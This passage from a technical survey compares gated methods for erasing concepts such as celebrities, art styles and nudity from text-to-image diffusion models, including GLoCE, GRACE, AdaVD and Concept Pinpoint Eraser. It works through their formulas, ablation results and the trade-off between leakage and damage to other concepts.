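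The same list includes eight people who are themselves targets, such as Chris Evans. This causes no conflict because each target has a separate adapter. It should even help, since Hugh Jackman's adapter learns not to act on Chris Evans, whom another adapter erases.

Erasing 100 artistic styles shows a larger difference between domains. With Concept Pinpoint Eraser, the CLIP score for the erased styles fell from 29.63 to 20.67, the score for 100 kept styles stayed at 28.95, and the face detector still recognised 89.80% of the celebrities. After MACE erased the same styles, kept styles scored 28.58, but the detector recognised only 10.79% of the celebrities. Neither method used celebrity anchors in this test. MACE's anchors were styles and COCO captions, and its protection evidently didn't extend to faces.

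### What happens without the gate

To test the gate, Lee and colleagues trained only the low-rank correction BA, with the anchoring loss and robustness training unchanged. They also removed each of those two, and tried a simpler design labelled "gate only". All the versions erase the same 50 celebrities:

| Version | Erased celebrities recognised | Kept celebrities recognised | Kept styles, CLIP score |
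|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.37% | 88.26% | 29.01 |
| Correction without the gate | 9.83% | 83.96% | 25.64 |
| "Gate only" | 1.13% | 84.34% | 28.53 |
| Without the anchoring loss | 0.07% | 72.54% | 28.12 |
| Without robustness training | 2.23% | 88.31% | 29.02 |

Without the gate, both leakage and spillover get worse. A weaker adapter would normally erase less and preserve more, so the gate does more than weaken the adapter.

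The gate mainly protects styles, while the anchoring loss mainly protects kept celebrities. Removing the gate lowers the CLIP score for styles by 3.4, compared with 0.9 for removing the anchoring loss. Recognition of kept celebrities drops by 4 points without the gate and by 16 without the anchoring loss. The learned gate seems to separate celebrities from paintings largely by itself, but it needs examples to separate one celebrity from another. In SPM, the gate mainly protected concepts close to the target and the anchoring loss mainly protected distant ones, because SPM's gate needs no training and its anchors are mostly far from the target.

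The simpler gate removes most of the leakage and most of the damage to styles, but it preserves other celebrities barely better than no gate. That fits the Bill Clinton example if the simpler design lacks the attention step, though the paper doesn't describe that design in detail. The attention step can be very small. At rank 1 instead of 16, the complete system still preserves 87.63% of the other celebrities and leaves 0.74% of the erased ones recognisable.

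Robustness training barely reduces preservation and removes five-sixths of the remaining leakage on these ordinary prompts. It matters more against prompts written to defeat the erasure.

Lee and colleagues don't explain how the ungated version in their ablation combines its 50 corrections. The complete system uses gate values to choose one correction per token, but the ungated version has no gate values. If it adds all 50 corrections, some of the damage comes from interference among adapters, and the gate would look less important in a test with a single target. They also measure images rather than gate values, so readers can't tell whether the last 0.37% comes from closed gates or weak corrections.

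### Marking the target's own tokens

A token gate can be much cruder than this. Carter (2025), in *ACE*, scales down the keys and values of the tokens that belong to the target:

new Kⱼ = Kⱼ ⊙ (1 − gⱼ u),  new Vⱼ = Vⱼ ⊙ (1 − gⱼ u)

Here gⱼ is 1 if token j relates to the target and 0 otherwise, u is a learned vector, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. If every entry of u is 1, the token contributes no content. The factors gⱼu form a rank-1 matrix, which is presumably why Carter describes the method as gated low-rank adaptation.

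Carter points out that deleting the name's tokens fails when other words evoke the concept. A mask that marks only those tokens has the same weakness, because changing u has no effect on a prompt where every gⱼ is 0. The method adds fine-tuning on adversarial descriptions of the target. Its main results, such as near-zero accuracy on erased objects, come from the mask and the fine-tuning together, so they don't show how much the gate contributes.

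### Subtracting the target without training

*Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdaVD, which calculates the edit directly from the target's name. AdaVD has no learned parameters of its own, so it is a gated edit rather than a trained adapter. Wang, Li and colleagues change only the values because they think keys mostly determine where something appears in the picture and values determine what appears.

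AdaVD takes the encoding of the last word in the target's name, such as "gogh", which has already taken in the earlier words. In each layer, W_V turns this encoding into a value vector t. For every prompt token except the start marker, with value v, the system computes

new value = v − s · g · (t·v / t·t) t

g = σ(p(cos(t, v) − ε))

The fraction times t is the component of v that points along t. If s·g is 1, AdaVD removes exactly that component. For named objects, styles and celebrities, Wang and colleagues set p to 100, the threshold ε to 0.93 and the strength s to 2:

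| Cosine between token and target | g | Share of the component subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | about 0 | 0% |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 9% |
| 0.93 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 0.96 | 0.95 | 191% |

Above the threshold, the token ends up pointing away from the target. Wang and colleagues report a cosine of 0.65 between "Mickey" and "Snoopy", and at that similarity the gate for Snoopy is closed. Without a gate, the same projection would be a linear edit to W_V and would remove a component 65% as long as Mickey's whole vector.

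In a test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, AdaVD lowered Snoopy's CLIP score from 28.51 to 20.28, while SPM lowered it only to 23.89. For Mickey, FID against the original images was 5.72 with AdaVD and 33.06 with SPM. AdaVD's FID was 2.32 for "dog" and 6.07 for "legislator". These changes are very small, but they don't depend simply on how similar a concept is to Snoopy, since "legislator" changed slightly more than Mickey. Perhaps the gate opens a little for other words in the prompts.

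AdaVD erases some styles less well. When the target was Monet, its CLIP score for that style fell only from 29.02 to 26.30, while Concept Ablation reached 24.53. AdaVD changed the other artists' styles far less, with an FID of 6.50 for Picasso compared with 132.10 for Concept Ablation. For Van Gogh, AdaVD matched SPM's erasure and had much lower FID scores for the other artists.

The main practical advantage is fast preparation, which took 4 seconds for erasing ten concepts, compared with about 20 hours of training for SPM. Generating each image took 1.8 seconds, twice as long as with permanently edited weights and about the same as with SPM.

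The threshold sets how much the edit spares concepts like Mickey. When Wang and colleagues lowered it to 0.6, below Mickey's cosine of 0.65 with the erased concept, Mickey's images changed visibly. At a threshold of 0.7, the gate should have stayed almost closed for Mickey, and a gentler slope should have opened it further. But at a strength of 2, a slope of 40 changed Mickey's images less than steeper slopes did. This makes sense if some of Mickey's tokens have cosines above 0.7 in some layers, because a gentler slope opens the gate less above the threshold. A single cosine for the two concepts doesn't show this variation across tokens and layers.

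### A separate threshold for each layer

*Uni-AdaVD* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to newer models, including FLUX, which processes text and image tokens in the same attention layers. The method edits the text values only in FLUX's first 19 blocks, which still keep text and image features separate, and only during the first 6 of 30 denoising steps. Starting the edit after those steps doesn't reliably remove the target.

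FLUX also uses a different text encoder, T5, in which every token can attend to every other token, so a concept spreads across the prompt. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, zeroing the values of the content words removes Snoopy, but in FLUX neither that nor zeroing the end markers works reliably. Uni-AdaVD therefore builds its reference vector for T5 by averaging all the tokens of the target's name.

Zhou and colleagues measured how closely prompts for Snoopy and prompts for Mickey match the Snoopy reference in each of the 19 blocks. Snoopy prompts generally score higher, but both the scores and the gap between them change from block to block. Three invented layers show what that does to a fixed threshold. The last two columns assume a threshold halfway between the two cosines and a slope of 100:

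| Layer | Snoopy cosine | Mickey cosine | g at 0.5: Snoopy, Mickey | Midpoint | g at midpoint: Snoopy, Mickey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00, 0.00 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50, 0.00 | 0.40 | 1.00, 0.00 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.65 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.675 | 0.92, 0.08 |

With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the gate opens wrongly for Mickey in layers A and C and only halfway for Snoopy in layer B. No other fixed value works for all three layers, because Mickey's score in layer A is higher than Snoopy's in layer B. Layer C stays difficult even with its own threshold, because the two characters' scores there are so close.

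Zhou and colleagues set each threshold according to the gap in that block, although they don't give an exact formula. They compared the result with a fixed threshold of 0.5:

| Setting | Snoopy, CLIP score | "Dog", FID | "Cat", FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited FLUX | 28.08 | – | – |
| Fixed threshold | 24.99 | 34.56 | 59.63 |
| Separate thresholds | 20.10 | 9.25 | 16.43 |

They tested only one fixed threshold, 0.5, which gave weaker erasure and more spillover than the separate thresholds. Raising it should reduce spillover but weaken erasure further, and lowering it should do the opposite, so no other fixed threshold is likely to beat the separate ones on both.

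If Mickey's scores helped to set the thresholds, he acts as an anchor concept and his own result isn't an independent test. With Snoopy erased, Mickey's FID was 16.66. SpongeBob's was about the same, 17.07, which suggests that the thresholds aren't tailored to Mickey. EraseAnything, a fine-tuning method for models like FLUX, erased Snoopy more thoroughly, with a CLIP score of 18.30, but its FID for Mickey was 36.31. SPM barely erased Snoopy from FLUX, with a CLIP score of 27.15.

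Editing only the values is also the better choice in FLUX. Editing the text keys alone left Snoopy's score at 27.14. Editing both keys and values lowered it to 19.95, hardly better than editing values alone, and raised the FID for "dog" from 9.25 to 78.22.

Prompts often only imply nudity, so erasing it requires a much more permissive gate. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Zhou and colleagues lower the threshold to 0.43 and average the reference over the last word of the target's name and the end marker. A detector found nudity 26 times in images generated from the I2P prompts, compared with 95 for the original AdaVD and 406 for the unedited model. But images for COCO captions changed more, with an FID of 17.23 compared with 11.10.

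Some systems use evidence of the target concept from beyond the text. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* uses a threshold to pick out tokens that still carry the target, then suppresses attention to them only in certain regions of the image. *Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) presents GLoCE, which puts the gate on the image features.

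## Gates that read the image while it is being generated

Gong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *DSS* that a sensitive word in a prompt doesn't always lead to sensitive content, and that prompts with no sensitive words can still produce it. Their system therefore checks the cross-attention features in the middle of the U-Net, which combine the text with the partly generated image, and corrects them only if they show signs of the target concept.

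Two systems use image features to gate an adapter. GLoCE (CVPR 2025) computes a gate value at every image location, so in principle it can change one face and leave the face beside it alone. GRACE (September 2026) averages over the whole image and computes one value per layer.

### How GLoCE replaces the target's features

Lee, Lim and Chun's GLoCE (*Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*) needs no training. They calculate all its parameters from a few generated images. To erase a celebrity, they generate three images of each concept involved and record the layers' features at every location during denoising steps 10 to 20 of 50. This takes about two minutes per target on an A6000 and adds about 100,000 parameters.

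At each location, GLoCE turns a layer's output x into

new x = (1 − g) x + g (Px + b)

If g is 0, nothing changes. If g is 1, Px + b takes the place of x. The two parts of the eraser are

P = η · V_R V_Rᵀ · (I − V_T V_Tᵀ)

b = η μ_R − P μ_T

Here μ_T and μ_R are the mean features of the target and the replacement. The columns of V_T are the target's top 16 principal components, the directions in which its features vary most, and the columns of V_R are the replacement's top two. The strength η is 1 for celebrities.

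Putting b into the formula gives Px + b = η μ_R + P(x − μ_T), which makes the steps easier to follow. Take an invented layer with three features. The target has a mean of (4, 1, 0) and varies along the first entry. The replacement has a mean of (0, 1, 3) and varies along the second. For x = (6, 2, 1):

1. Subtracting the target's mean gives (2, 1, 1).
2. The factor I − V_T V_Tᵀ removes everything along the target's principal components, which gives (0, 1, 1).
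3. The factor V_R V_Rᵀ keeps only what lies along the replacement's principal components, which gives (0, 1, 0).
4. Adding the replacement's mean gives (0, 2, 3).

The formula adapts LEACE, a method first used on language models. LEACE edits features so that no linear predictor can recover a concept from them, and otherwise changes them as little as possible. Lee and colleagues keep the first condition but aim for a result close to the replacement instead of the original. The first condition requires the output to be uncorrelated with the target's 16 main directions, so P must map each of those directions to zero. The rest of x is uncorrelated with them, so P can project it onto the replacement's directions, which gives the product in the formula. The bias b then makes the average edited feature equal to η μ_R.

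V_R has only two directions, so the edited features can vary in two ways, even in a layer with 640 entries. GLoCE therefore overwrites the target more than it adjusts it. The gate is essential because the same eraser, at full strength, would overwrite any other face too.

### Measuring what sets the target apart

The gate gives each location a score and compares it with a threshold γ:

score(x) = ‖Vᵀ(x − β)‖²

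g = σ(α (score(x) − γ))

For celebrities, β is the mean feature of images generated from "a celebrity". Lee and colleagues call this generic class the surrogate, a word that other papers use for the replacement. V holds the main directions in which the target's features differ from β, and the standard setting uses only one direction.

Subtracting β removes what most celebrity pictures have in common. Suppose George Clooney's feature is (5, 6), Morgan Freeman's is (6, 3) and the average celebrity's is (5, 2). Without the subtraction, V would point along (5, 6), and the scores would be 61 for Clooney and 38 for Freeman. After the subtraction, Clooney's feature is (0, 4) and Freeman's is (1, 1), so V points along (0, 4) and the scores are 16 for Clooney and 1 for Freeman.

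The score is a square, so it doesn't depend on the sign of the difference. A face that differs from the average celebrity by (0, −4) would also score 16, even though it differs in the opposite direction from Clooney's. The gate would open for that face too unless the threshold were higher.

### Setting the threshold from similar celebrities

Lee and colleagues set the threshold with anchor concepts. They asked ChatGPT for 500 celebrity names, and for each target they choose the three whose text encodings are most similar to the target's. They generate images of these anchors and take the highest score at any location, since a face may cover only a small part of the picture. The threshold is

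γ = mean of these maximum scores + τ₁ × their variance

If the mean is 10, the variance is 2 and τ₁ is 2.5, then γ = 10 + 2.5 × 2 = 15.

Two more settings determine the slope α. The gate should reach u = 0.99 at a distance τ₂ above the threshold, and τ₂ is a thousandth of τ₁:

α = ln(u / (1 − u)) / τ₂ = 4.595 / 0.0025 = 1,838

| Score | g |
|---|---|
| 14.99 | 0.00000001 |
| 14.9975 | 0.01 |
| 15 | 0.5 |
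| 15.0025 | 0.99 |
| 15.01 | 0.99999999 |

In practice, the gate acts as an on/off switch, because it opens almost completely within a range of 0.005, while typical anchor scores in the example differ from their mean by about 1.4.

In the preprint, Lee and colleagues report the same main accuracies as in the CVPR version, but with τ₁ set to 1.5 and τ₂ to half of τ₁. These settings produce a noticeably different gate. In the example, the threshold would be 13 and the gate would open gradually between about 12 and 14. This section uses the CVPR settings.

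Adding a multiple of the variance is an odd choice, because the variance doesn't scale like the scores. In the example, the margin of 5 is about 3.5 standard deviations, so anchors should almost never open the gate. In a layer whose features were ten times smaller, every score would be 100 times smaller. The mean would be 0.1 and the variance 0.0002, so the threshold would be 0.1005, only 0.04 standard deviations above the mean. Almost half of the anchors' maximum scores would exceed it. The same τ₁ can be strict in one layer and lax in another. A multiple of the standard deviation would avoid this.

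### Two celebrities in one picture

Most tests of erasure use prompts that name either a concept to erase or one to keep. Lee and colleagues put both in one prompt, such as "A portrait of Elon Musk and Amanda Seyfried". They erased 50 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and paired them with 100 others. They selected 600 prompts from these pairs for which a face detector recognised both people in the original model's image with at least 99% confidence, so the original model would score almost 100% on both.

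After erasure, a target counts as recognised if it is the detector's first guess. A kept celebrity must also reach a confidence of 90%.

| Method | Targets recognised | Kept celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|
| GLoCE | 1.17% | 95.17% |
| GLoCE without the gate | 0.67% | 74.83% |
| MACE | 9.50% | 81.83% |
| UCE | 0.00% | 20.67% |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 17.17% | 13.17% |

In a test of 600 images, the gate preserves 122 more of the faces meant to be kept and fails to erase three more targets, which is a very good trade-off. Sample maps of the gate values show it opening around the target's face in several layers and at several denoising steps, but Lee and colleagues don't measure how often it opens elsewhere.

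Three-quarters of the kept faces survive without the gate, which is surprising because the eraser would then overwrite every location. Information that bypasses the edited layers may preserve these faces. The complete system uses only the eraser with the highest gate value at each location, so it is unclear, as with Concept Pinpoint Eraser, how the ungated version combines its 50 erasers.

The gate doesn't fully protect the second face even when only one eraser is installed. In tests that erased Anne Hathaway, Anna Kendrick, Elon Musk or Bill Clinton alone, the detector recognised 94.67% to 96.67% of the kept celebrities, about as many as with 50 targets. The other 49 erasers therefore seem to add little damage, and most of the loss probably comes from the eraser that is supposed to act. Its gate may also open on the second face, or later layers may mix information between the two regions.

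The same kind of test works for objects. When "dog" was erased and the prompts named both a dog and another object, the reported recognition accuracy with GLoCE was 5.08% for the dog and 92.37% for the other object, compared with 7.63% and 83.90% with MACE. When "airplane" was erased, GLoCE left 8.47% of the airplanes recognisable, so it erases objects less completely than faces.

None of the competing methods in the two-celebrity test has a gate, which is an important omission because a token gate could also erase one name and spare the other. On prompts that name only one person, reading the image gives no clear advantage. GLoCE left 0.95% of the 50 erased celebrities recognisable and preserved 88.38% of the others, compared with 0.37% and 88.26% for Concept Pinpoint Eraser. The two papers give identical scores for MACE, UCE and the unedited model, so the tests appear to be the same. The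 unedited model scores only 90.86% on kept celebrities because this test doesn't select prompts by the detector's confidence. Running Concept Pinpoint Eraser on the two-celebrity prompts would show whether a separate gate for each location is worth having.

### Which parts of the eraser matter

Lee and colleagues removed parts of the eraser on the same 600 prompts and left the gate in place:

| Version | Targets recognised | Kept celebrities recognised |
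|---|---|---|
| Complete eraser | 1.17% | 95.17% |
| Without V_T | 2.17% | 95.33% |
| Without V_R | 3.00% | 94.67% |
| Without b | 6.67% | 93.50% |
| Without V_T and V_R | 3.00% | 95.67% |
| Without all three | 12.17% | 96.50% |

The bias has the largest effect on erasure. Without the projections V_T and V_R, the eraser presumably writes the replacement's mean into every location where the gate opens, and this alone leaves only 3% of the targets recognisable. Adding the projections removes another 11 faces in 600.

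Without all three parts, the eraser presumably sets the features to zero, because if it left them unchanged, the detector would still recognise nearly every target. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* also uses zeroing, as the last of three stages. It stretches a 32 × 32 attention map to the size of each layer, applies a cut-off to get a mask, and sets all features inside the mask to zero. In GLoCE's test, replacing the features worked better than zeroing them, but GLoCE has no earlier stages to weaken the target first.

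The choice of replacement also affects leakage. Lee et al. replace each erased celebrity with the average features of the three least similar people in their pool of 500. Using similar people instead raised recognition of the erased celebrities from 1.17% to 10.50%, and using "a person" raised it to 9.67%. Recognition of the kept celebrities stayed between 95% and 97%. Bui et al. and Zhang et al. found that distant replacements do more damage to other concepts, but they edited weights that all concepts share. A gate that is mostly closed for other people gives the replacement little chance to affect them.

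Lee and colleagues note that with only one distant replacement, the model may draw that person instead of the target, so they use three to make this less likely.

### Trading one gate error for the other

The multiplier τ₁ moves the threshold and leaves the eraser unchanged, so it shows the trade between false and missed openings directly. The second column applies each setting to the example with a mean of 10 and a variance of 2:

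| τ₁ | Threshold in the example | Targets recognised | Kept celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 1.67% | 80.17% |
| 1.0 | 12 | 1.67% | 85.83% |
| 2.5 | 15 | 1.17% | 95.17% |
| 5.0 | 20 | 6.50% | 97.83% |

Raising τ₁ from 0.5 to 2.5 saves 90 kept faces without increasing leakage, evidently because the targets score well above the anchors. But raising it from 2.5 to 5 saves only 16 more kept faces and lets through 32 more targets. Lee and colleagues didn't test any values in between, so the best setting could lie on either side of 2.5.

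They also let the gate measure more than one direction:

| Directions in V | Targets recognised | Kept celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17% | 95.17% |
| 2 | 2.33% | 95.50% |
| 4 | 5.50% | 97.33% |
| 8 | 13.00% | 98.67% |
| 16 | 14.83% | 98.83% |

Each new direction describes the target in more detail, but it also adds to the anchors' scores, as Lee and colleagues explain. The threshold rises with those scores, so the gate misses more targets. Extra directions have much the same effect as a stricter threshold. Four directions with τ₁ at 2.5 give almost the same result as one direction with τ₁ at 5. The extra misses therefore don't prove that one direction separates people best. A fair comparison would lower τ₁ as the number of directions grows.

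The choice of anchors and of the generic class affects mainly the kept celebrities:

| Setting | Targets recognised | Kept celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Three similar anchors, "a celebrity" as the generic class | 1.17% | 95.17% |
| Dissimilar anchors | 1.00% | 90.50% |
| All 100 kept celebrities as anchors | 1.33% | 96.00% |
| "A person" as the generic class | 0.83% | 93.83% |
| "An object" as the generic class | 1.00% | 91.33% |
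| The empty prompt as the generic class | 0.67% | 87.83% |

Dissimilar anchors presumably have lower scores, which lowers the threshold. The gate then opens for more people who resemble the target, which loses 28 more kept faces and prevents only one more leak. Using all the kept celebrities from the test as anchors improves retention by less than a point, so GLoCE's high retention doesn't depend on having seen them. Even a single similar anchor gives 94.00%.

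The gate preserves images of other people less well when β comes from a more general class. If β comes from the empty prompt, for example, x − β still contains everything that makes a picture a celebrity portrait, and other celebrities share most of that.

A gentler slope makes both errors worse because more locations get a partial correction. With τ₂ at a tenth of τ₁ instead of a thousandth, the detector recognised 2.33% of the targets and 90.67% of the kept celebrities. The result of lowering u from 0.99 to 0.8 is harder to explain. This should have the same effect as making τ₂ about 3.3 times larger, which, judging by the other runs, would lower retention by about a point. However, the reported scores are 4.67% for targets and 88.67% for kept celebrities. Some other setting may have differed between the two sets of runs.

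Raising the eraser's strength η from 0.5 to 3 lowers retention of the kept faces from 98.17% to 91.17%. The eraser therefore affects some of those faces, either because the gate opens on them or because the edits spread to them. Weakening the eraser to η = 0.5, where the targets' recognition rate is 4.83%, gives slightly better results on both measures than raising τ₁ to 5.

Lee and colleagues ran all these comparisons on the same 600 prompts they used for their main result. The settings they chose may therefore work slightly better on those prompts than on new ones, though the large effects are unlikely to disappear.

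### Weaker results on Stable Diffusion 3

GLoCE preserves much less on Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. The test again puts a target and a kept celebrity in one prompt, with one target erased at a time:

| Method | Barack Obama recognised | Others recognised | Queen Elizabeth recognised | Others recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLoCE | 9.64% | 75.90% | 8.82% | 74.51% |
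| LEACE | 8.43% | 40.96% | 15.69% | 29.41% |
| ESD | 2.41% | 2.47% | 14.71% | 35.29% |

GLoCE is still far better than the alternatives, but both its errors are several times larger here than on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a single target. There, it never left more than 2% of the targets recognisable or lost more than about 5% of the other faces. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because it reduces one error but increases the other.

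Lee and colleagues don't explain the drop. The transformer processes text and image tokens together, so information about the target may spread over more locations, and the direction that the gate measures may separate people less well. The eraser could also be the cause. A run without the gate would help show whether the gate or the eraser caused the drop, but they ran that ablation only on the older model. Judging by the percentages, each test probably had only about 80 to 100 images, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a fall of 20 points is too large to be chance.

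### One gate for each layer

In *GRACE*, Gong, Liang and colleagues (2026) use a trained adapter and a gate that needs no anchor concepts. They first find the directions in which the target's features vary. They generate images from 500 prompts about the target and collect features from seven cross-attention layers in the middle and later parts of the U-Net. They give more weight to prompts whose text encodings are closer to that of the target's name. In each layer, they keep the fewest principal components that account for 99% of the weighted variation. For the singer Ariana Grande, this took 6 to 12 directions per layer, out of 640 or 1,280.

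The adapter A is a small network with one nonlinear step, and it processes each location separately. Its training goal comes from the prompt itself. Let c be the CLIP encoding of the prompt and s the encoding of the target's name, both with length 1. The goal is

c − (c · s) s

rescaled to length 1. This removes the part of the prompt that points towards the target and keeps the rest, so nobody has to choose a replacement. Training decodes the model's current estimate of the finished image and pulls its CLIP encoding towards this goal. A second loss penalises the share of the adapter's change that lies outside the target's directions.

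Gong and colleagues call the goal a safe anchor, but it isn't an anchor concept, meaning a separate concept to keep. The goal also fails when the prompt is only the target's name, because subtracting s from itself leaves nothing.

During generation, GRACE averages a layer's features over all locations, which gives one vector h. If V holds the K directions for that layer, then

E = ‖Vᵀh‖ / ‖h‖

g = σ(40 (E − τ))

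The projection energy E is the length of the part of h that lies along the target's directions, divided by the length of h. It ranges from 0 to 1, and all locations in the layer share the resulting gate value.

A second factor depends on the denoising step t, which counts down from 50 to 1:

m(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(t − t_start))

new x = x + m(t) · g · A(x)

With t_start at 30, m is 0.05 at step 33, 0.5 at step 30 and 0.95 at step 27. The adapter therefore stays almost off while the image is almost entirely noise. Gong and colleagues choose t_start separately for each target, because an earlier start erases the target more thoroughly but also changes neighbouring concepts more.

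### A threshold based on chance

Any vector will have some energy along K directions just by chance. If h pointed in a random direction in a space with C dimensions, each dimension would hold 1/C of its squared length on average, and K of them would hold K/C. Gong and colleagues take the square root, because E measures length, and add a small margin:

τ = √(K/C) + 0.03

For Ariana Grande, three of the layers give these thresholds:

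| C | K | Chance level | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 6 | 0.068 | 0.098 |
| 1,280 | 8 | 0.079 | 0.109 |
| 640 | 12 | 0.137 | 0.167 |

At the chance level, the gate's value is g = σ(40 × (−0.03)) = σ(−1.2) = 0.23, so the adapter would run at almost a quarter of its strength even on an image unrelated to the target.

Real features aren't random either, and Gong and colleagues say that their calculation gives no guarantee for harmless images. The directions in V account for 99% of the variation in pictures of the target, which must include many differences in background, pose and lighting. Other pictures vary in those ways too, so they may well score above chance. GLoCE deals with this by subtracting the average celebrity and checking the scores of similar people, but GRACE does neither. Its developers recorded a fall in projection energy during training, but acknowledge this doesn't show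 that the gate rarely opens by mistake.

### What each kind of gate can protect

Averaging over the image makes the gate depend on how much of the picture the target covers. Suppose that features on the target are (1, 0), features elsewhere are (0, 1), and V points along the first entry. If the target covers a share f of the image, the average is (f, 1 − f). With the threshold of 0.109 from the middle row above:

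| Share of the image | E | GRACE's g, everywhere | Ideal location gate, on the target | Ideal location gate, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.51 | 1 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 1 | 0 |

A layer gate can thus miss a small target, such as a face in a crowd. When it opens, it applies the adapter to the whole picture, including any other people in it. This doesn't always damage their faces, because GRACE's adapter computes a separate correction for each location and may have learned to leave other faces unchanged, but that protection would come from the adapter rather than the gate. Gong and colleagues report no test in which one prompt includes both a target and a person the model should preserve.

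A layer gate can protect an image that doesn't contain the target, and averaging may make this protection more reliable. A single unusual location can open GLoCE's gate at that spot, but it hardly changes an average over hundreds of locations. A layer gate also suits targets that fill the picture, such as an artist's style, because there is no other region to protect. GLoCE can handle styles too, but the only evidence it gives for prompts that combine a style with a celebrity who should be preserved is sample images.

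### Tests of GRACE

The gate's ablation uses nudity as the target on Stable Diffusion 1.5. CLIP score and FID measure preservation on COCO captions, and the unedited model's CLIP score is 26.73:

| Version | Images with nudity | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.0% | 25.38 | 19.27 |
| Without the gate | 0.0% | 22.15 | 27.50 |
| Without weighting the prompts | 0.0% | 22.84 | 25.69 |
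| Without the loss on other directions | 0.0% | 21.30 | 28.30 |

The gate recovers about 70% of the CLIP score that the ungated version loses. Restricting the adapter's directions during training matters slightly more. But no version produced any nudity, so the test can't show whether the gate weakens erasure. GLoCE's ablation is more informative because its leakage could rise or fall.

The paper describes the energy gate and the step factor m(t) under the same heading, so the ablation may have removed both. If so, some of the benefit comes from leaving the early steps alone rather than from detecting the target. The complete system still loses 1.35 points, so it still changes images for everyday captions.

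When erasing a single cartoon character, GRACE does about as well as SPM or somewhat better. With Snoopy erased, his CLIP score was 20.07 with GRACE and 19.38 with SPM, so SPM erased him slightly more. GRACE had lower FID for the other three characters, but the difference was large only for Pikachu, at 19.74 with GRACE and 32.37 with SPM. The scores were 25.23 and 26.63 for Winnie the Pooh, and 21.07 and 21.99 for Hello Kitty.

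GRACE removes less of the target concept on newer models. With separate adapters for each model, it reduced the share of images with nudity from 31.6% to 10.7% on SDXL and from 30.0% to 12.6% on a fast version of FLUX. SPM reduced it to 15.3% and 18.3%, respectively, and preserved other content about as well.

Gong and colleagues also erased up to 50 celebrities:

| Targets | Targets recognised | Kept celebrities recognised | COCO CLIP score |
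|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | about 90% | 90.12% | 26.73 |
| 10 | 1.46% | 88.71% | 25.78 |
| 20 | 2.16% | 86.94% | 24.11 |
| 50 | 3.29% | 83.02% | 22.86 |

The falling CLIP score is consistent with each new adapter adding a partly open gate to unrelated images. With 50 celebrities erased, GLoCE's score on COCO captions fell only from 31.34 to 31.33. The two tests aren't equally hard, though, since MACE lost 9.06 points in the GRACE comparison and only 0.96 in the GLoCE comparison. GLoCE's loss is about 1% of MACE's in the same test, while GRACE's is 43%, so GLoCE still affects images from everyday captions far less.

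## Running many gated adapters in one model

A service that has to remove one cartoon character usually has to remove others too, so most practical uses put many adapters into one model. Several gates can open on the same prompt, so the system needs a rule for combining the adapters' corrections.

### Adding, choosing and chaining

SPM adds all the adapters' corrections, each scaled by its gate value. In GLoCE, Lee and colleagues apply only the module with the highest gate value at each image location. Concept Pinpoint Eraser does the same for each text token. In MapRoute, Li and colleagues pass the encoded prompt through the selected adapters one after another.

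The rules give different results when two targets are alike. Suppose a model has adapters for both Mickey and Minnie, and one feature measures how much the picture looks like a cartoon mouse. For a Mickey prompt it stands at 4. Each adapter would subtract 4 at full strength, and the gate values are 1 for Mickey and 0.5 for Minnie:

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add all | 4 − 1 × 4 − 0.5 × 4 | −2 |
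| Highest gate value only | 4 − 1 × 4 | 0 |
| Chain | 4 → 0 → 0 | 0 |

Adding the adapters' outputs removes the mouse one and a half times. If the adapters run in a chain instead, the Minnie adapter receives an input that no longer contains a mouse and, if its training worked, leaves it unchanged.

GLoCE's rule becomes a disadvantage when a prompt asks for two targets in the same place, such as Snoopy in the style of Van Gogh. Only one module can act at each location, so either Snoopy or Van Gogh's style may survive there. Adding the corrections applies both, as does chaining two mappers. Different layers in GLoCE can choose different modules, which may reduce the problem.

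GRACE is designed to keep the benefits of adding the adapters' corrections together. Gong and colleagues give each adapter its own gate but reweight the corrections by how much the adapters' directions overlap, because a plain sum would change the shared directions more than once.

Chaining has its own weakness, because the order of the mappers can matter. For example, Li and colleagues suggest "cat" as a replacement for "truck". If "cat" is also a target, the cat mapper has to run after the truck mapper. But MapRoute selects mappers based on the original prompt, so a prompt for a truck may not select the cat mapper. The model would then draw a cat, even though that concept was supposed to be erased. Developers can avoid this by never using one target as the replacement for another.

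### How false openings accumulate

A gate that rarely makes mistakes can still cause trouble when it is one of many. If each of n gates wrongly opens on a share p of harmless prompts, and the errors are independent, the share of prompts with at least one false opening is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| False openings per gate | 10 gates | 50 gates | 100 gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
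| 7.18% | 52.5% | 97.6% | 99.9% |

The last row uses the rate that Nguyen and Patel measured for their nudity classifier on COCO captions. With 50 gates, the total stays below 5% only if each gate opens wrongly on at most about one harmless prompt in a thousand. Confirming that rate for a gate takes about 3,000 harmless test prompts, none of which opens it. The 500 neutral prompts that FADE uses to set its thresholds would be too few.

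Real errors aren't independent, because all the gates read the same prompt or image and many of the targets resemble one another. A portrait of an actor who isn't a target may look a little like several actors who are, while a picture of a kitchen looks like none of them. Suppose 50 gates never open wrongly except on the 2% of prompts that ask for other celebrities, where each opens half the time. Each gate's overall error rate is still 1%:

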